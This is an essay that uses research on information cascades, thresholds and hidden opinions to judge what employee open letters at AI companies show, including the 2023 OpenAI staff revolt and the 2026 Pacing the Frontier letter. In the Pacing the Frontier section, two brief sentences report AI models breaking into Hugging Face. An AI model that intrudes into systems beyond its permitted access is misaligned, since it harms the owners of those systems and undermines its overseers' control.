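Random assignment solves this problem best. In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang showed some restaurant customers a list of the five most popular dishes, and demand for those dishes rose by an average of 13 to 18%. A list can also increase sales by drawing attention to a dish, so they showed other customers a list of dishes described only as samples. The sample list had no significant effect, so customers were apparently learning from what others had ordered.

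In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could download songs by unknown bands. Only some of them could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. Separate groups started with the same songs, so any large difference between them had to come from chance and imitation. When people could see others' choices, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of success.

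Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could become real in *Leading the Herd Astray*, by inverting the popularity rankings shown to some of 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became more popular as a result, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. An organiser who exaggerates early support for a staff letter might likewise gain real signatures, although some employees would sign because they expected the protest to win.

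Decisions about kidney transplants have higher stakes than choices of music, and they can be wrong in a way that musical taste can't. When a donor died in the United States, the allocation system offered each kidney to compatible patients one after another until somebody accepted. A patient who was 20th in line knew that 19 others had turned the kidney down, but privacy rules and short deadlines left almost no chance to ask them why. *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) analysed 9,384 such decisions in Texas. Patients accepted 2.9% of offers, and the average accepted kidney went to the 34th person in line.

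In 58 cases, both kidneys from one donor went to patients in the sample. On average, one kidney went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th, although their medical measures were identical. This gap is weaker evidence of herding than it looks, because Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted first. Even if patients had decided at random, the second kidney would have gone to a later patient.

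The stronger evidence comes from a statistical model of what each patient knew. The model accounted for how well the kidney matched the patient, how long it had been on ice, and the patient's chance of a better offer later. Patients still became less willing to accept a kidney as more people ahead of them refused it. Zhang also tested whether the patients might all have known something bad about the kidney that the researcher could not see, and found that this explained their decisions less well than learning from earlier refusals did. The conclusion depends on the model being roughly right, since nobody randomly assigned the refusals.

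Patients refuse kidneys for different reasons. One may have received a favourable report from a doctor and still decide to wait for a better kidney. The next patient sees only the refusal and takes it as a sign that the kidney is worse. In Zhang's simulations, patients made much better use of the available kidneys when they could learn why earlier patients had refused. Similarly, a letter on which each signer added a sentence about what they personally had seen would tell outsiders more than a list of names.

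Bank runs resemble staff revolts more closely, because people have to act quickly and nobody wants to be last. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda (2000) studied Irish immigrants with savings in a New York bank during the panics of 1854 and 1857. Recent immigrants mixed mainly with people from the same part of Ireland, so the researchers could infer who was likely to know whom from places of origin and New York addresses. They found that these networks were the main influence on who withdrew their money.

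Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri (2012) studied the records of individual depositors at an Indian bank that suffered a run after another local bank failed. Depositors were more likely to withdraw if people in their social network had done so, and less likely if they had a long relationship with the bank. Because the study compares customers of the same bank, news that reached everyone equally can't explain the differences. But neighbours may also hear the same rumours from someone else, and a depositor who thinks the bank is sound still has reason to withdraw before the money is gone. The study is therefore clearer evidence that panic spreads through personal ties than of what people learned from one another.

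### How far the results apply to a company

The small stakes in most experiments are less of a problem than they seem. Tripling the payments did not stop people from counting a shared source twice, and kidney patients seem to have followed strangers' choices even when their own health was at stake. The bigger difference is that laboratory participants earn money for being right, while an employee who wants a protest to succeed because they would gain financially has less reason to care whether the colleagues who have already signed know anything.

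Employees talk to each other constantly, which participants in laboratory experiments usually can't do. Zhang's simulations suggest that discussion should help when people pass on what they saw themselves. But discussion also spreads one person's story to everyone, and Enke and Zimmermann found that people overcount a repeated source even when they know exactly where it is repeated. Discussion could therefore make a company's staff more confident without making them better informed.

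Everyone in the urn game wants the same thing, to guess the urn correctly. Among employees who disagree about how much risk is acceptable, some would break a run because they want something different, so the share of people breaking a run who hold contrary evidence would probably be below 84%.

Colleagues also know each other before a dispute begins and have to work together afterwards. Knowing who tends to be careful could help them, as it helped the Chicago professionals. But employees who refuse to sign may lose friends or a promotion. No participant in the experiments faced those risks, and a student at UCLA who broke a run and turned out to be wrong lost only 90 cents. Wrong runs are therefore probably less likely to break in a company than they were in the laboratory.

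## Joint letters and threats to quit

In a cascade, earlier signatures change what an employee believes. Earlier signatures can also change what an employee stands to gain or lose by signing. One engineer who threatens to resign over a decision will probably lose both the argument and the job. If 600 of 700 colleagues make the same threat, the company will probably give in and nobody will have to leave.

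Suppose that quitting would cost an engineer $1 million, and that the company gives in 1% of the time when ten people threaten to quit and 98% of the time when 600 do. If the engineer joins the threat and quits when it fails, the expected cost is $990,000 with ten people and $20,000 with 600. These figures are invented, but they show why an engineer might refuse to sign on Friday and then sign on Monday, once hundreds of others have, without changing their mind about the decision. Economists would call this a coordination motive, a reason to act that grows stronger as more people act the same way.

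### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the standard account of such choices, defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. A threshold combines everything that matters to the person, including conviction, fear and money, so two people with the same threshold may have different opinions.

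Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but it works equally well for 100 employees deciding whether to sign a letter. One employee has a threshold of 0 and will sign alone. Another has a threshold of 1 and will sign once one other person has, and so on up to 99. The first signature brings in the employee with a threshold of 1, those two signatures bring in the employee with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 sign.

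If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the employee whose threshold is 1, the first employee still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, and the letter ends with one name. The two groups are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe a unanimous revolt in one and a lone malcontent in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

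The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of staff whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have signed by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and signing stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also applied the rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 12, a letter in a group of 100 stalls at about four signatures. If it is 13, everyone signs. The average employee is equally willing in both groups, and an outsider would have no way to see the small difference in spread.

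Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured ones, because a small strike is more dangerous for them. AI company employees whose visas depend on their jobs are in a similar position. They may sign a joint letter late, or never, even if they agree with all of it.

A person's threshold for joining collective action depends on more than safety from punishment. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009) attributes the decision to join partly to a desire to affiliate with the cause and partly to a guess about its chances of success, based on how many others have joined. A person can join for either reason without knowing anything about the facts in dispute.

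### Hidden opinions

High thresholds can conceal widespread agreement. When social or material pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People who disliked their governments had hidden their views, so each of them underestimated how many others felt the same.

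The pressure can also reverse once a protest is clearly winning, when people who preferred the old order have reason to claim they always opposed it. Interviews with signers after a successful staff revolt are therefore poor evidence of why they signed.

People can misjudge opinion even among their own neighbours. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each session had 30 men from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. Overall, 87% of the men agreed. But when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses of how many of the others in their session agreed, about three quarters guessed too low.

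The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every participant chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who weren't told the figure, 23% chose the app. Telling them raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, the wives of men who had been told were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6%) and to have had an interview (up 5 points from 1%). The study was too small to establish whether more of them had found work.

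Bursztyn and colleagues think the men mainly changed their view of what others would accept, not their own opinion, but they did not ask the men for their own opinions again. In another survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions much more than men who often did. The three dismissed researchers said that OpenAI's safety staff have become afraid to speak since the dismissals of October 2026. If that is true, the staff are probably also becoming worse at guessing what their colleagues think.

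### Knowing what others know

Even correct guesses may not be enough, because each person also has to expect the others to act, which depends on what the others know. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Michael Chwe's *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000) models this with an example that can easily be adapted to an office. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev would each sign a protest, but only if sure that at least three of the four will sign. Ana and Cleo each confide in Ben and Dev, but Ana and Cleo don't talk to each other, and neither do Ben and Dev. Ana knows that three people are willing (herself, Ben and Dev), but she doesn't know about Cleo. For all Ana knows, Cleo supports the board, in which case Ben would know of only one willing colleague, Ana, and wouldn't sign. Ana therefore can't rely on Ben, and all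 four stay silent for the same reason. If Ana, Ben and Cleo had all talked together, those three could have signed safely.

Like the shared room, a public list of names lets people see that others support a protest. It can therefore set off a protest that everybody already supported, and the sudden rush of signatures need not mean that anyone has learned anything new about the board's decision.

Outsiders can still learn something from who joins. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, which grew from thousands of people in September 1989 to hundreds of thousands by early November. Lohmann argued that people watching used the turnout to judge how bad the regime was, discounting committed dissidents, who would have marched anyway, and giving more weight to people with moderate views.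 By the same reasoning, outsiders learn less from a letter signed by a company's best-known critics than from one with fewer signatures, all from people who had never complained before, especially if they signed while it was still risky.

### When a larger crowd discourages people

In most models of protest, people are more willing to join when they expect a large turnout. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games*, using Hong Kong's annual 1 July democracy march. A week before the march, they asked more than 1,200 students at one university whether they planned to go and how many classmates they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates planned to attend. Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone.

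The students did the opposite of what most of the models predict. When they learned the true turnout figure, those who had guessed too low raised their estimate and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs and became more likely to march. The students reported their own attendance, but a separate check suggested that they answered sensitive political questions honestly.

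Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for three explanations. Some students may have stayed home because the march could succeed without them. Some may have feared that a bigger march would provoke a crackdown. Others may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd. The researchers ruled out the idea that students mainly treated turnout as evidence about the quality of the cause, since that would have pushed their decisions in the other direction.

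They don't expect every protest to work this way. The march was part of a long movement in a city that still protected basic rights of assembly. They think a large expected turnout is more likely to attract people to a single confrontation that ends in victory or defeat. An ultimatum from a company's staff resembles that kind of confrontation. A petition to a government is closer to the march, so an organiser who announces that hundreds have already signed may lead some others to think they needn't sign.

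### Why near-unanimity is hard to interpret

Suppose 700 employees each have independent evidence about whether a decision was sound, and each person's evidence has a 70% chance of being correct. They sign a protest only if their own evidence indicates that the decision was unsound. If it was unsound, about 490 will sign, and the total will almost always be between 450 and 530. A total of 665, or 95%, would be practically impossible.

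A list that long therefore rules out the possibility that hundreds of people each acted on their own moderately reliable evidence. The two main possibilities left are that nearly everyone saw the same very clear evidence, or that nearly everyone was under the same pressure, whether from colleagues or from a shared financial interest. Both produce almost the same count. If 95% of staff would sign in nine out of ten cases of clear evidence and in eight out of ten cases of strong pressure, the count favours clear evidence by only 9 to 8. Outsiders therefore have to ask whether the signers could have seen such evidence. Most of those who signed the OpenAI letter of November 2023 could not have.

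A letter signed by 60% of employees can be more informative than one signed by nearly all of them. When people sign mainly because others do, letters tend either to stall early or to get nearly everyone's signature, as in Granovetter's bell-curve example. A total near the middle suggests that many people decided for themselves, unless the company is split into two camps that each act as a bloc.

### Telling belief from coordination

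If outsiders can find out how people came to sign, they have better evidence than the number of signatures alone. The table compares what they should expect when there is pressure to sign.

| What to check | If most people sign from conviction | If most people sign because others do |
|---|---|---|
| Order and timing | People sign soon after reading the letter, whatever the running total | Few people sign until the total looks safe, then most sign at once |
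| Names | Some people sign anonymously | Almost everyone signs by name |
| Secret ballot | Support is close to the public count | Support is well below the public count |
| Abstainers | They had different evidence | They had less at stake or fewer ties to the signers |

The timing of signatures is easy to misread, because news coverage can produce a sudden surge when many people hear of the letter on the same day. The first signatures are more useful evidence, since those signers accepted the risk before anyone could assure them that others would join. Outsiders could identify the first signers if the organiser published the time of each signature.

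An anonymous signature can be stronger or weaker evidence of belief than a named one, depending on the pressure employees face. It is stronger when colleagues expect everyone to sign, because someone who signs only to satisfy them gains nothing by signing anonymously. When the employer is hostile to the letter, a named signature is stronger evidence because the signer has accepted a personal risk. In both cases, outsiders have to trust whoever checked that the anonymous signers work at the company.

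A secret ballot removes the pressure to be seen taking the expected side. If 95% of employees sign in public and 60% vote the same way in secret, at least 35% of the staff publicly supported something they would not vote for. But a secret ballot doesn't remove financial motives. An employee whose shares will lose half their value if the chief executive leaves can vote for that person's return in private for the same reason as in public. The wording of the ballot therefore matters, because employees may answer "Should the board reverse its decision?" according to their own interests, while "Do you think the board had a real safety concern?" is at least a question about what they believe.

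Employees may also doubt that a ballot their employer runs is secret. Researchers can address this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with the sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.8, about 80% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed an individual answer. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in a national survey of about 1,500 Saudi men and found that 80% supported women working outside the home. When asked directly, 82% supported it, so the men had apparently been giving their real opinions.

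The method needs many respondents. In a company of 700, the estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction, assuming the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of about 1. An estimate this rough would be enough to show that a 95% count greatly overstated support, but not to settle a close question.

### "A Right to Warn"

The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 had only thirteen signatories, too few to protect one another. None of OpenAI's current staff signed by name, which suggests they felt pressure not to. The seven people who did give their names therefore took a greater risk than the anonymous signatories, and their signatures are stronger evidence of concern.

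The letter's signatories wanted companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Someone might risk their career for that principle without having seen anything alarming at work. The signatures are good evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak freely, but weaker evidence of what they would have said.

### The letters about the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. While the two sides were negotiating, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to refuse the same demands.

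The letter describes a coordination problem almost in Chwe's terms. It accuses the Pentagon of trying to split the companies by making each fear that its rival would give in, which can work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The letter's stated purpose, quoted by Reece (2026), was to create "shared understanding and solidarity". Its organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, wanted the signatures to influence other people at the two companies as well as the public.

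On the evening of Thursday, 26 February, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). This growth is consistent with a threshold model, but also with more people hearing about the letter each day.

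About half of the first 450 signers stayed anonymous, after the organisers had verified that they worked at the two companies. This suggests many saw some risk in giving their names. The risk was probably smaller at Google, where the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to Dean to ask for the same limits.

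Outsiders can learn very little from the fact that an employee didn't sign. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, most of whom didn't work on AI and may never have seen the letter. Even at OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 staff, the first 40 or so signers were a tiny minority.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, went further and filed a court brief supporting Anthropic after the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. They said they were acting in a personal capacity. There was about one of them for every thirty people who signed the petition, but this ratio is weak evidence of how many signers were willing to go further, because a legal brief usually has far fewer signatories than a petition and Nolan does not report how many people had the chance to join.

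OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The other OpenAI signers had not threatened to leave, so staying did not contradict what they had signed.

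These signatures are reasonably good evidence of what the signers wanted, because the signers were supporting a competitor against a valuable customer. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because whether a government should use AI for mass surveillance is a moral and political question, and an engineer at Google has few private facts that would help an outsider answer it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

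The largest of the letters, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

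The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 (24%) were anonymous. A day later the total was 1,224. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared slightly later counts with staff numbers on LinkedIn, and thezvi quoted the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

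| Company | Signatories in the saved copy | Estimated share of staff | Response of the company or its chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter and helped shape its wording |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Did not immediately respond to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment to CNN; chief executive disagreed |

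The remaining 18 came from smaller AI companies and from firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. Trask's figure for Google is probably too high, because he divided by about 10,000 employees, while the signatories include people from other parts of a much larger company, such as its cloud business.

Outsiders can't tell who signed first, because the site lists senior people at the top and most of the anonymous entries at the end. But about 93% of the signatures present a day later were already there shortly after the announcement, so most signers can't have been reacting to several days of publicity. Colleagues or organisers may still have told them privately who else was signing.

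An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed under his real name and that the organisers chose to list him as Roon, so they evidently knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. Readers depend entirely on the organisers' checks for the 267 anonymous entries.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies officially endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of these two companies who signed were agreeing with management, so signing carried almost no risk and might even have pleased their managers.

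About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign a letter that their own chief executive had signed, so any pressure to join can't have been very strong. The 24% of signers who stayed anonymous gained no credit with their bosses, which also suggests that pressure was weak. Even so, the signatures aren't strong evidence of new danger. Anthropic attracts people who were already worried about AI, and many of them would presumably have signed a similar letter before they saw an unreleased model.

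A company's support may also be self-interested. Critics of AI regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. A company in the lead might welcome a system that fixes everyone's pace, because it would keep rivals from catching up. Joseph Krisciunas, an OpenAI signatory, called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how governments might use the technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands, and that he signed because he wanted people to design something better before a crisis.

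The objection is a good reason to discount endorsements from the leading companies, which might have supported the letter for commercial reasons even if they thought the danger was small. It doesn't show that the danger is small. Rules that limit the frontier could also restrict the leaders most, since they are closest to automating their own research. An ordinary engineer with shares in a leading company has some financial interest in regulatory capture, but much less influence over whether it happens.

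Meta is the most useful comparison because its leaders disagreed. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter and wrote that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Semafor reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7, said that Meta declined to comment.

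A Meta employee's signature is better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's, because the Meta signer had no official endorsement to follow. But the difference may be modest. The Meta signers may not have known that Zuckerberg would disagree so publicly, and having their chief scientist on the list gave them some protection. Zuckerberg's view is open to the same suspicion as the other companies' endorsements, since a firm trying to catch up would lose from a rule that held everyone at the same speed.

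The letter's mild wording makes the signatures harder to interpret. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Thezvi praised the letter for saying about as much as it could without losing important signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems while some signers were thinking of human extinction.

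The signatories' own comments support Soares on this point. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted careful planning to come first. The most an outsider can safely conclude is that all 1,134 signatories think the option to slow down would be worth having.

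The number of employees who sign a statement can depend heavily on its wording and on company support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions were met. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind among the signatories, and none of those companies' leaders. Nine months later, 533 people at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of them had probably become more worried, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. But the new letter asked for much less, and their bosses were signing it too, so the increase can't be used to measure how far opinion had moved.

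Some signers cared more about informing each other than about persuading outsiders. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies could see that everyone else also wanted to slow down. A signature can help show this even if the signer gives up nothing by signing, because someone who wants to slow down only if others do has little reason to lie about it.

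Whether common knowledge would be enough depends on what the companies want. Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing no matter what its rivals do. If that is right, knowing that rivals would also prefer a slower pace won't slow them down unless somebody can check and enforce an agreement. Klingner's hope fits an easier case, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would too. The letter's request for technical tools makes sense in either case, since companies would need a way to verify what their rivals were doing.

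Outsiders who want to know about the risk itself can learn more from the signatories' comments than from the number of signatures. In the saved copy, only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a comment, and most of those made general arguments that anyone could make. A few described their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives high-level instructions to Claude, which runs the experiments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said in a separate post that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

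## The November 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI

Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the November 2023 letter, although very few of them knew why the board had fired Sam Altman. Several of the people who knew most have since testified under oath, so outsiders can now compare what the signatures seemed to mean that week with what some signers say they were thinking.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the directors announced that they had dismissed Altman after what OpenAI called a "deliberative review process". They said his lack of candour had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. They made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive and expressed their "utmost confidence" in her. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as the company's president.

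Brockman resigned the same day, writing "based on today's news, I quit", as Fortune (2023) reported. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people quit that night, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. No company had yet publicly offered any of the four a job, so they risked more than colleagues who only threatened to leave, although a researcher of Pachocki's standing could expect offers. Brockman also had a personal grievance, because the board had just demoted him.

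On Saturday night most employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis. Murati was among them, a day after taking over Altman's job. Many employees posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

Altman went back to the office on Sunday, but the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. The negotiations appeared to end at about midnight in California, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). Satya Nadella then announced that Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Microsoft also promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

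The staff letter became public within hours. On Monday Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined his company, and some of OpenAI's investors explored legal action against the board. Three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were still holding out that night. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that they were prepared to test whether the staff would leave. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return, according to Fast Company.

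### The letter and its signatures

The signers wrote that the "process" by which the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had jeopardised the company's work. According to VentureBeat, they complained that the directors had given the company's leaders no specific facts or written evidence for their allegations. They also accused the directors of telling those leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

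If the signers reported that remark correctly, it must have sounded reckless to people whose jobs depended on the company. But it is harder to fault as a description of the directors' duty. They ran a nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity. The independent directors held no shares, so they were freer than the staff to put that purpose ahead of the company's survival.

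The signers demanded that every director resign, that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they said, they would leave for Microsoft "imminently", though two sentences earlier they had written only that they "may choose to resign". They did not have to hand in a resignation to sign, so signing did not commit them to leaving.

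It is still unclear who drafted the letter. VentureBeat described twelve high-ranking employees, including the chief scientist and director Ilya Sutskever, as its lead signers. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of OpenAI's venture capital investors, which she did not name, had helped draft it. An investor would have had an obvious reason to help, since its stake might have become worthless without Altman. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, which summarises Brockman's account, describes staff cancelling Thanksgiving plans and gathering in Bay Area backyards to organise. Brockman recalled that so many people tried to sign that Google Docs temporarily crashed.

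Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave the earliest count, 490, citing WIRED. The number then grew through Monday 20 November.

| Time on Monday | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 490 | 64% | WIRED |
| Before 6 a.m. | 505 | 66% | VentureBeat |
| 1:27 p.m. | 700 | 91% | VentureBeat |
| 5:10 p.m. Eastern | 738 | 96% | WIRED |
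| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

Some early reports gave the size of the staff as 700, which made the first 505 signatures look like 72% of the company.

The letter mentions Microsoft's new research group, so nobody can have signed this version before Nadella announced the group. Unless the organisers carried names over from an earlier draft, about 500 people signed within six hours, in the middle of the night. Most of them had probably made up their minds over the weekend, when they saw hundreds of colleagues take Altman's side in public.

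When 505 employees had signed the letter, about 265 had not, and 242 of those signed by the end of the day. They knew by then that most of the company had already signed. The numbers don't show whether this influenced them, because many had presumably been asleep when the letter started to circulate and may simply have woken up, read it and agreed.

### The missing names

Only about 23 employees had not signed the letter by the end of Monday. Some may have been ill or on leave, so outsiders can't tell how many refused.

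Observers noticed that the first list included few alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One informal check used "Language models can explain neurons in language models," an OpenAI paper from earlier in 2023. It had ten authors, one of whom had already left the company. Of the other nine, only two were on the first list, one of them Sutskever. A later list of 702 names included five of the nine.

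If these nine people had been as likely to sign as everyone else, there would have been about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer on the first list and about a 0.5% chance of finding five or fewer on the later one. The gap is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but it could easily mislead. The nine worked closely together and may have discussed whether to sign, in which case they made fewer than nine independent decisions. Whoever made the comparison also picked a single paper. And the later list was not final, so some of the four missing authors may have signed that evening.

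One of the four was Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable future systems. He posted publicly that he thought the board should resign, and another of the four, Leo Gao, liked the post. Leike evidently agreed with the letter's main demand and had some other reason for not signing, such as not wanting to threaten to join Microsoft. An outsider who knew only that he hadn't signed might have guessed that he was siding with the directors.

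The missing names suggest that safety researchers were slower to sign than their colleagues. They had more reason than most to care whether the board could restrain the company, and therefore to hesitate. Outsiders can learn something about the researchers' priorities from this, but it is weak evidence about the directors' reasons for firing Sam Altman, because the researchers mostly did not know those reasons either.

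### What signing could gain or avoid

Staff had a financial reason to sign the letter, regardless of what they thought of Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a planned purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Shontell reported that the buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal would almost certainly not go ahead without Altman.

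That December, Business Insider interviewed current and former employees about the letter. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises their accounts. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with shares worth about $2 million over four years, and some people had much more. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

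Shares worth $2 million gave an employee less reason to sign than it seems, because the other signatures would probably decide the outcome anyway. If the shares would be worthless without Altman, and one more signature raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing was worth $2,000 to that employee. But signing had almost no downside, so even a small gain would have been enough reason to sign.

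Staff also told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. They considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, as DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) also noted. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would cover the shares they would lose. The job offer still made signing safer, because the signers would have somewhere to go if the letter failed and OpenAI fell apart.

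Some employees said they had felt pressured to sign. Outsiders had speculated about this during the week, pointing out that if Altman came back, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for him. The interviews support that guess for some employees but don't show how common the fear was. Unlike the financial motive, this pressure doesn't fade as more people sign, because the last few who haven't signed are the most conspicuous.

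Other employees were loyal to Altman and Brockman, or angry at the directors. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united. This is not a civil war," one researcher wrote on X, in a post quoted in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023). The Business Insider interviews a few weeks later had a very different tone. The researcher was posting publicly during the dispute and had good reason to make the staff sound united. The people interviewed had less need to impress the board, but they were a small group who had chosen to talk to a reporter, who may have given the most space to the most surprising answers.

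Former employees also had a financial reason to stay quiet. Fortune reported that, until May 2024, many were bound by agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back, but former employees could not be sure of that when they decided whether to speak.

### What the review and the trial added

WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023, examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm ruled out safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors and customers as reasons for Sam Altman's dismissal.

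WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' November announcement had accurately described their reasons. This means the directors acted because they thought Altman had not been candid, though it does not establish that they were right about him. The review is limited as evidence because the board that commissioned it had taken office through Altman's return and published only a summary. But the finding about the old board's statement did not help Altman, which makes it more believable than the new board's praise for him.

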